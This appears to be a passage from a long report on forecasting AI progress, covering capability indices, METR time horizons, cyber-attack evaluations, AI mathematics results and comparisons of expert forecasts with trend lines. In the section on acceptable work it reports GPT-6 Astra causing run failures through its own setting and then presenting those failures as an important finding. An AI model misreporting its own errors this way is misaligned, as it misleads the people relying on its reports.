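The horizon grew 7.3-fold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1 and 7.4-fold in the 11 months from o1 to Opus 4.5, so its doubling time fell from about 224 days to about 119. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, also estimated that the doubling time fell, from a historical value of about 210 days to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

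The two measures agree fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that ratio, a gain of 6 points a year would mean a doubling every 10 months, and a gain of 14 points a year would mean one every 4.3 months.

### The break of 2024

Epoch has estimated in two ways when ECI began rising faster. The earlier analysis covered 149 models up to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the highest score reached by each date, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where they meet. The best fit put the change at 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Resampling the data gave speed-ups from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and dates for the change from March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

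Epoch AI later sorted models by type, using scores from 1 September 2026. The record rose 14 points a year among reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, and 6 points a year among other models.

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after the whole range of dates that the earlier analysis gave for the break. These models could still have caused the break, because those dates are probably too early. The analysis required its two lines to meet, and when a series jumps, a continuous line can only follow it by starting to climb before the jump. Fitting a separate line to each type of model avoids this problem.

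The jump came at a different time for each company, according to Epoch's September scores.

| Company | Earlier model | Reasoning model | Gain in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, August 2024: 129.1 | o1-mini, September 2024: 136.6 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024: 133.1 | R1, January 2025: 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024: 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025: 141.8 | 7.5 |
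| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro, February 2025: 135.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025: 144.6 | 9.0 |

DeepSeek is the clearest case, because R1 started from the same pretrained model as V3 and came out 25 days later. Google's case is less clear, because it had already released a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in January 2025, which scored only one point more than the ordinary version.

The faster trend continued after spring 2025, by which time every company had made its jump, so one jump per company cannot explain it alone. OpenAI's best score rose about 2 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then about 16 a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Anthropic's best score also rose about 16 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, but it had already been rising 11 or 12 a year before the company's jump, as Anthropic caught up with OpenAI. The sharp bend in the record therefore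 partly reflects how little OpenAI, then the leader, had improved in the preceding year and a half, when its pretraining loss was also flat.

Longer reasoning explains part of the jump. In Epoch's early scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 136.2 without extended reasoning, 138.3 with up to 16,000 tokens of it, 139.1 with 32,000 and 139.2 with 64,000. Its predecessor scored 133.6. A little under half of the 5.6-point gain came without extended reasoning, and nearly all the rest came from the first 32,000 tokens. A developer can get that second part just by letting the model reason for longer, but the gains soon level off.

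### Eight curves on four measures

A break in a trend is easy to see afterwards, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve would have forecast four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML alone. The slowest-growing curve was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. The other six were separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential.

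Epoch tested the curves by hindcasting with an expanding window. For ECI, it fitted every curve to the AI models released up to June 2024 and compared the forecasts with all later models. It then added one model at a time, refitting and forecasting again, until the data ran out. Epoch judged the curves mainly by their typical error up to six months ahead. It also left out single observations, or blocks of them, to see whether a different curve would perform best.

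Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the pair of separate lines performed best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate.

Six-month tests cannot settle whether the trend is straight or accelerating. Take a straight line that rises 14 points a year and a curve that starts at the same pace but speeds up by 3 points a year every year. The two differ by 0.4 points after six months and 1.5 after a year. Both gaps are smaller than the uncertainty in a single strong model's score, since Epoch's 90% range for a model such as Fable 5 is about 3 points either side. After three years the gap is 13.5 points, almost a year of progress, so curves that a hindcast cannot separate can give very different forecasts for 2029.

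WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch suggests this is because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change in slope. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a computer can check the answer. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

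Two features of the comparison favour its conclusion. First, the division into reasoning and non-reasoning models comes from hindsight. There were no reasoning models to fit a line to in June 2024, so the winning pair of lines would not have predicted the jump, though it adapted quickly once a few such models existed. Second, only one of the eight curves, the one with a free bend, could slow down over time, so the test could hardly have found that progress was levelling off, as an S-curve eventually does. However, the time horizon has shown no sign of levelling off since April. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's update of 20 November 2026 found the time horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

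### Forecasting ECI

In September 2024 the best non-reasoning model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 132.7 points. At 6 points a year, the record would have reached about 143 by June 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, nearly 20 points higher, which is more than three years of progress at the old pace.

Even this forecast uses later data, because Epoch's rate of 6 points a year includes models up to February 2025. A forecaster in September 2024 who used only the first and last values then available, as Farmer and Lafond do, would have found a rate of 4.2 points a year and predicted 140. A very attentive forecaster might have started from o1-mini, then twelve days old, and predicted 147. That is still 15 points too low, because o1-mini's score reflected the jump but not the faster growth that followed.

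The steeper line has been much more accurate so far, though over a much shorter time. Epoch fitted it to reasoning models up to June 2026. For early November it gave 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174 for the next record. On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Taken at face value, that is 6 points above the line, or about five months ahead of it, and Epoch's newsletter described it as beating the trend.

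But the scale had changed in the meantime. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the September data and 162 in Lee's later post, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166, and by November Epoch put it at 169. Epoch refits the index whenever new results arrive, so old scores can change. It also now fits the index by Bayesian methods, whereas the September analysis used refits to resampled data. Because Epoch holds Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, any such change can widen or narrow the gaps between scores above 150.

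If both shifts stretched all scores above 150 in proportion, the November record of 174 would be about 169 on the September scale (between 167 and 171, allowing for rounding). The line's forecast of 168 would then have been almost exactly right. This correction rests on only two models, however, and Astra may have gained its 3 points from new test results of its own. In that case, Fable 5.2 really was well ahead of the trend. Either way, a forecaster who compares a November score with a September line should first put both on one scale, because the change of scale alone can cause an error of 5 points, which is as large as four months of progress.

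OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, and a similar acceleration in ECI should have shown up by now. From June to November, the record ECI score rose at about 15 points a year on the corrected figure, close to the earlier rate, and at 27 points a year on the uncorrected one.

### Forecasting the time horizon

Simple extrapolation predicted METR's time horizons fairly well until late 2025. A doubling every 210 days from GPT-4's five minutes gives 97 minutes for August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 137. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that larger-scale reinforcement learning might take the horizon to eight hours by then, which would have been 3.5 times GPT-5's actual result. By the end of November, the same trend gave 2.3 hours, but Opus 4.5 reached 4.8.

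In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra of METR allowed for a possible speed-up and forecast 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this forecast was much too conservative. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

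The 12-hour estimate had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Compared with the central estimate for Opus 4.5, the low end would mean that the horizon was doubling every year and a half, and the high end every three weeks, so forecasters could learn almost nothing about the rate from this one additional model.

The range is so wide because few tasks in the set were still hard enough for the models. A curve locates the 50% point well when a model passes many tasks shorter than that point and fails many longer ones. When a model passes most of the long tasks too, the 50% point lies near or beyond the longest tasks in the set, and a few results can move it a long way. Between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5, the average score rose from 72% to 75%, while the estimated horizon rose from 2.7 hours to 4.8. Cotra adds that the set had far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that METR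 had often guessed how long the long ones take humans.

METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal, citing the news site The Information, reports that with these tasks, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish work that would take a person about 40 hours, a working week. Growth from Opus 4.5 at the long-run rate would have reached 16 hours after a year, and growth at Greenblatt's 2025 rate would have reached 31 hours. The 2025 rate clearly predicted the result better, although Opus 4.5 and the newer models were not measured on quite the same tasks.

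Such tasks are getting harder to make. If three people each attempted twenty tasks of 40 hours, the timing alone would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of one person's full-time work. At a doubling every 3.6 months, METR would need tasks ten times as long a year later. The more METR has to estimate human times instead of measuring them, the more the horizon depends on its staff's judgement of difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

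METR's *Notes* include one by staff member Thomas Kwa on the measure's limitations and one by his colleague Alexander Barry on how modelling choices change its estimates. These choices matter most for long time horizons, where results are missing and the estimates depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

### Capability has no natural unit

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) goes further and doubts that anyone can say whether AI capability is growing steadily, exponentially or slowly. Lewis argues that such statements need a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming, and that AI has no such scale. Lewis compares ECI to IQ, where the modelling assumptions fix the size of a point, so the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in cleverness as the step from 115 to 130.

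A time horizon has a real unit, but Lewis's problem remains. METR's data curve sharply upward when plotted in hours. On a logarithmic scale, they lie near a straight line until 2024. The same results look like constant progress if going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from 100 to 200, and like explosive growth if it counts as a hundredth of that step.

The objection also applies to the 2024 break. The record ECI score rose from about 126 to 130 before the first reasoning models and has been 137 or higher since. Nothing in the index rules out counting one point below 135 as much as 2.3 points above it, which would make the rate of progress constant and remove the break.

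No such rescaling changes the order of the models, though. For example, OpenAI's o1 would still rank above the later GPT-4.5, which it outscored by 5 points, with 90% ranges that do not overlap. A forecaster can therefore use the order of models and the dates on which they passed a given level, even if the distances between models are partly a matter of convention.

Lewis also suspects that the agreement between ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence than it seems. Developers train models towards the kinds of test that researchers use, and researchers choose tests with current models in mind, so the same distortion might have made both measures rise faster from 2024. WeirdML, a coding test that developers have not targeted, gives this some support because it showed no break in its trend. However, it is one test with a short record, and the argument would be stronger if several similar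 tests had also followed their earlier trends.

The choice of tests affects the slope. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for its own version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results link the private benchmarks to the public ones, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. o1 scores about 142.5 on both versions, but Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's and 174 on Epoch's. Progress between those two models was about 19.5 points a year on Anthropic's index and 16.5 on Epoch's. Part of the difference may be because Anthropic used its best internal settings for its own models.

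A single number also hides differences between fields. Lee's breakdown of the index gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 led with 167. Astra's six-point gap is about five months of progress on the overall trend. The index is a weaker guide to performance outside the domains that benchmarks cover well. METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the solutions by recent AI agents that pass the automatic checks of SWE-bench Verified, one of the tests in ECI. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

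## Can trends say when AI will gain a specific skill?

Two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra fell short in Epoch's trial of everyday work, a British government institute reported that the model had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Nobody could have predicted either result from the index, because it combines many skills and gives no date for any one of them.

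### Small gains in reliability, large gains in success

Many useful tasks are long chains of steps in which one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n. On a 100-step task, a model with 90% reliability per step succeeds about 0.003% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 37% of the time.

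Suppose that the error rate starts at 10% per step and halves every year, which would be a perfectly regular trend:

| Year | Error rate per step | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 8% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 73% |

Someone who tested only the whole task would see almost no success for the first year, and then the skill would seem to appear suddenly. A forecaster who tracked the error rate could have predicted this, but only if they also knew the number of steps. If the task had 200 steps, success would pass 50% a year later.

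The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on an actual task of this kind, a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished and completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview therefore completed about 40% more steps on average, while the success rate rose from zero to 30%.

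The formula fits these results only roughly. Finishing 30% of attempts implies 96.3% reliability per step. At that reliability, a model that stopped at its first failure would average about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. By the same formula, Opus 4.6 should have finished about two attempts in ten. Some steps are probably much harder than others, so weaker models get stuck at the same places.

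### Dating a skill from the index

A forecaster can also try to estimate what score on the Epoch Capabilities Index a skill requires, then calculate when the record will reach that score. The record is 174. If a skill requires 190 and the record rises 14 points a year, it will reach 190 in 16/14 years, or about 14 months.

If the estimate of 190 could be wrong by 10 points either way, the date could be wrong by 10/14 of a year, or almost nine months, so the skill might arrive after 5 months or after 22. This assumes that the pace stays at 14 points a year. If it fell to the 6 points a year typical of models that do not reason at length, the central estimate of the wait would grow to 32 months, and if the pace doubled to 28 points a year, the wait would shrink to 7 months.

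An uncertainty of 10 points is realistic for a skill that models barely have, because Epoch infers a test's difficulty from models' scores. Suppose the best model scores 5% on a new test. Epoch's formula then puts the test's difficulty 2.94/a points above the model's ability, where a measures how sharply scores rise with ability. The gap is 14 points if the test behaves like the ARC-AGI puzzles (a = 0.21) and 37 points if it behaves like the coding test WeirdML (a = 0.08). One informative score isn't enough to tell which value of a applies, so the difficulty is uncertain by about 11 points either way. If every model scores zero, the scores give only a rough lower limit on the difficulty.

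Gaining a skill can also take years. At the current pace, going from 10% to 90% takes about eighteen months (21 index points) on a test like ARC-AGI and almost four years (55 points) on one like WeirdML. Two forecasters who agree on the trend could still give dates years apart because one counts the first successes and the other waits for reliability.

### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and others popularised the term "emergent abilities" for skills that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Rylan Schaeffer and others replied in 2023 that many sudden jumps come from the researchers' choice of metric. Suppose a test asks for five-digit answers and gives credit only when every digit is right. As accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Scoring each digit separately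 would show steady improvement.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that can answer 0.3% of such questions will score zero on a 100-question test about three times in four, so it appears to have no ability.

The 2023 reply shows that a smoother measure can reveal progress earlier, as the count of completed steps did for Mythos Preview. But people often care about the all-or-nothing result. For example, once an attacker has entered a company's network, it doesn't help the company to know that the attacker's success per step had improved gradually.

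A smoother metric is also not always enough for prediction. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice tests. For each question, it measured the correlation between training compute and the models' results at each stage of scoring. The first stage was the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the correlation at this stage was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions.

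They then divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed options, and the share of questions with such a strong correlation fell to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced that share further. Using the Brier score, a smooth metric that accounts for the model's confidence, did not restore the correlation.

Forecasting a model's multiple-choice score requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one, because training changes all of them. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and the most likely wrong one 0.8%, while a larger model gives them 2% and 2.5%. The larger model is twice as likely to produce the right answer, but it picks the wrong one because that has the higher probability.

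The largest model in the study had about 13 billion parameters, so the exact correlations may not apply to today's models. Errors on different questions partly cancel out, which helps explain why an index can rise smoothly while single skills do not. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gadre and others that found clearer trends after averaging dozens of tests.

The link between compute and specific skills has since weakened further. The debate was mostly about how skills change as pretraining grows, but by 2025 reinforcement learning was producing large gains with no change in pretraining loss. Some skills also appear without anyone aiming for them. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks the ability to attack computer systems increasingly comes as a by-product of models' general progress in programming and working independently.

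### From no successes to every run

After Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack, AISI built harder networks. The hardest has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it (AISI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). Of the company's next two top models, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

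AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the results do not show how often the models would succeed against a company that was watching for them. Still, the change from one model to the next was very large, and the general index gave little sign of it. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored only four points higher on the index than GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test like ARC-AGI, a gain of that size would raise a 5% success rate to only about 11%. For the same gain to raise it to 95%, the test would have to be about seven times as sensitive to ability.

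Two things probably combined. A long attack turns a modest gain at each step into a large gain overall, and hacking improved more than the average skill did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a security company that tests AI models, gives results for the same pair of models on tasks of several kinds:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
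| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 27% | 59% |

FrontierCyber tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, so the difficulty labels would not have helped a forecaster predict the order in which it gained skills. They would have helped somewhat with GPT-6 Astra, which improved most on the Easy challenges. The zeros on Elite challenges leave open whether success is one model away or many.

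### Famous problems in mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems. By August 2026 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003. By the end of November AI had solved three more. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September. Proofs followed for Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, and the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that the written version of the Yang–Mills proof is 1,147 pages long.

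At the earlier rate of one solution in 26 years, the chance of a solution in any given three months was about 1%, so extrapolating from that record would not have predicted three. Data on AI's mathematical skill would have led a forecaster to expect faster progress, but the forecaster could not have known which problems AI would solve, because nobody knew how hard each one was for a machine. In April 2026 the mathematician Thomas Bloom listed the ten most important problems that Paul Erdős had left. One was the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved it the next month.

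### Have discoveries sped up?

Individual cases that attract attention may be a poor guide to the overall rate of discovery. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush gathered the public records they could find in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. They looked for a change in slope around January 2026, when they thought the effects of AI might start to show. AI agents collected and analysed the data. The researchers audited it but expect that some mistakes remain.

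The clearest acceleration was in reports of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. The last column of this table assumes that reports continue at the same rate for the rest of the year.

| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Share with a sign of AI involvement, 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 42% | 8-fold |
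| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | at least 46% | 11-fold |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 11% | 2.8-fold |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 1.3% | 2.5-fold |

Part of the increase could come from people looking harder, with or without AI. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of all reported vulnerabilities rose 45%, but the security company VulnCheck counted only 10% more that attackers are known to have used. Attackers may take months to use a flaw, so the gap could still close.

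METR found a likely but modest acceleration in mathematics. New combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though a paper is not necessarily a discovery. Lists of open problems that mathematicians drew up in advance provide better evidence. Of the 100 open problems on Ben Green's list, mathematicians solved 13 between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. Two more were solved, and half of another, in the first seven and a half months of 2026. Even if the half counts as a whole, the old rate would produce three or more solutions in that time about one time in nine, so METR was right to call the evidence weak. The three prize problems solved since then make the evidence considerably stronger.

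METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms. It looked at seven records of progress, including the NanoGPT training contest, the chess program Stockfish and the company Gurobi's software for planning problems. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 on fixed hardware, and AI accounts for none of that gain. Cunningham and Rush found the lack of clear acceleration puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system improved the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. METR's finding is partly out of date, because in October AI models produced algorithms that are faster in theory for several standard problems.

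Secrecy may explain some of the difference between fields. Software companies publish the vulnerabilities they fix, but AI companies have good reasons to keep better training methods secret. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with running the training process behind its more efficient token generation, a gain that would not appear in any of METR's seven records. METR also suggests that companies may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities, or that some fields suit the models better, but it cannot separate these causes with its data. A forecaster who knows that models have a new skill still has to guess how much companies will use it and whether they will publish the results.

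### Acceptable work

A computer can often confirm a vulnerability or a proof, but office work is harder to judge. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models realistic tasks from Epoch's own work and graded them on the criteria Epoch would use for an employee. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October). The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every task if an employee had submitted it.

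The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

A model that scores 65% may be much less than two-thirds of the way to automating the work, because the points it misses may be the hardest and because work usually has to be right in every important respect. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each one 65% of the time, it would meet all ten 1.3% of the time. At 95% each, it would meet all ten 60% of the time. A model could therefore start producing acceptable work suddenly even if its average score rises slowly. This has already happened with basic chart-making, which Epoch removed from the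 trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

The next month, Hong tested the index's new leaders, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and they still fell short of the standard. This suggests that leading the index is a poor guide to whether a model can take over a particular job.

AI has improved quickly at paid freelance work, but this progress is hard to extrapolate. The Remote Labor Index measures how often evaluators judge an AI's work on real projects, such as animation or architecture, to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% of projects to 15.8%, which Fable 5 achieved with improved supporting software. After another period of the same length, a straight line would give 29%, growth by the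 same factor would give almost exactly 100%, and an S-curve like the one in Epoch's formula would give 58%. Two results are too few to tell which of these is right.

### Skills that are easier to forecast

Forecasts of when AI will gain a skill improve once models have part of it. Suppose the best model scores 30% on a test with a discrimination of 0.1, and the index rises 14 points in the next year. Epoch's formula predicts a score of 63%. For a rise of 10 to 20 points, it predicts between 54% and 76%, a far narrower range than anyone could give for a test on which every model scores near zero.

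Forecasters have had some success predicting progress on tasks that a computer can check and that resemble existing tests. The long-run trend in METR's time horizon, which is based mostly on software tasks, gave fairly good forecasts until late 2025. Developers can train models on large numbers of such tasks, so progress on them tends to continue, and researchers can measure it cheaply and often.

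Trends can forecast a skill badly even when success is easy to check. A computer can tell at once whether a player has won the strategy game Slay the Spire. In six months, according to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. If struggling meant winning 10% of runs, the index trend implies that the same improvement on an ARC-AGI-like test would take eighteen months.

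The date when a skill becomes widely available may be easier to predict than when it first appears. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 the best open-weight model did about as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. If the lag stays the same, open-weight models will match the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, in about May or June 2027. This forecast depends on a single measurement of the lag, but it doesn't require an estimate of how hard the skill is, because one model already has it.

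## Have trend lines forecast better than experts?

When a trend gives no usable date for a skill, planners usually turn to experts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study in which experts forecast politics less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. AI might be harder to forecast than politics because it relies on scientific breakthroughs. The paper still gives grounds for optimism, because long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been regular, and experts could use that regularity in their forecasts. Researchers have since scored both expert forecasts and trend extrapolations, most thoroughly on the cost of energy.

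### Energy costs

In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for a central estimate of a future cost and a range around it. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares such estimates for six energy technologies with forecasts from four trend methods, some based on time and others on production. The study started each forecast from a past year and compared it with the actual cost in 2019, at most ten years later. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the actual cost nine times in ten. CMCC, a climate research centre involved in the work, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the trend methods' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The trend methods' central forecasts were also closer for five of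 the six technologies.

Both groups were too pessimistic, with central forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this to policies and market forces that changed the whole energy sector. If so, the errors had a common cause, and five out of six is weaker evidence than it would be if the errors were independent.

Both experts and trend lines can miss a change of pace, as wind power shows. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that the cost of onshore wind fell 35% to 46% per doubling of experience over about five years, two to four times the long-run rate. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts surveyed in 2015 did not expect this, and that their new cost forecasts five years later were about half the old ones. Extending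 the long-run rate would also have underestimated the fall.

The worst forecasts came from people who had a trend and overrode it. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collects 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020, made by nine teams using large models of energy, the economy and the climate. The average projection was 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but the cost actually fell 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection would have left the cost at 77% of its original level, when it actually fell to about 20%. Extending solar power's long-run fall of roughly 10% a year would have given 35%, which is also too high but much closer.

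Many of these models contain an experience curve, but their builders also limited how fast solar power could spread and assumed that costs would never fall below a set floor. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below those floors. The modeling teams call their results projections, not forecasts, and Way and colleagues acknowledge that such models do better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels. Like most hindcasts, those by Way and colleagues used production figures from after the forecast date. However, they point to a forecast published in 2010 that used the experience curve and came far closer to the 2020 cost of solar power than any of the models.

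### The tournament of 2022

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021 with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. They predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Scores on both rose much faster than they expected. In a follow-up for 2023, forecasters' predictions were again too low, and AI experts' predictions were even lower.

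A larger test began in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, and 38 now have known outcomes. Four of those 38 concerned AI's performance on tests. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
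|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events with a 9% probability happen fairly often, so no single row is strong evidence against the forecasts. If the four outcomes had been independent, the probability of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' figures. They were not independent, because faster progress in language models would make all four more likely, so the superforecasters made one large mistake about the pace of AI rather than four separate ones.

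The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so experts do not underestimate all technology. For 2024, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the total was 0.01 million. Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

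Many of these questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, and simple rules tend to do well on both. Scores on the AI tests rose quickly, so a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate.

Forecasts of spending were no better. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a median forecast of $35 million for the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024, and its experts gave $60 million. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 had already cost $60 million. If the cost then grew 3.5-fold in a year, its average rate since 2020, the superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of six.

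Underestimates of growth compound over time. Epoch's model turns trends in spending and methods into a date for transformative AI, defined as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The median date was 2036 with Epoch's inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. The biggest cause of the gap was the assumed growth in spending. That assumption is an average up to 2050, and spending growth must have slowed by then, so the low rates are easier to defend than the $35 million.

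### Trend methods on AI benchmarks

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) also tested trend lines for AI, but without comparing them with expert forecasts. It extrapolated benchmark scores to models trained with ten times as much compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. The method needs compute figures, which developers now rarely disclose.

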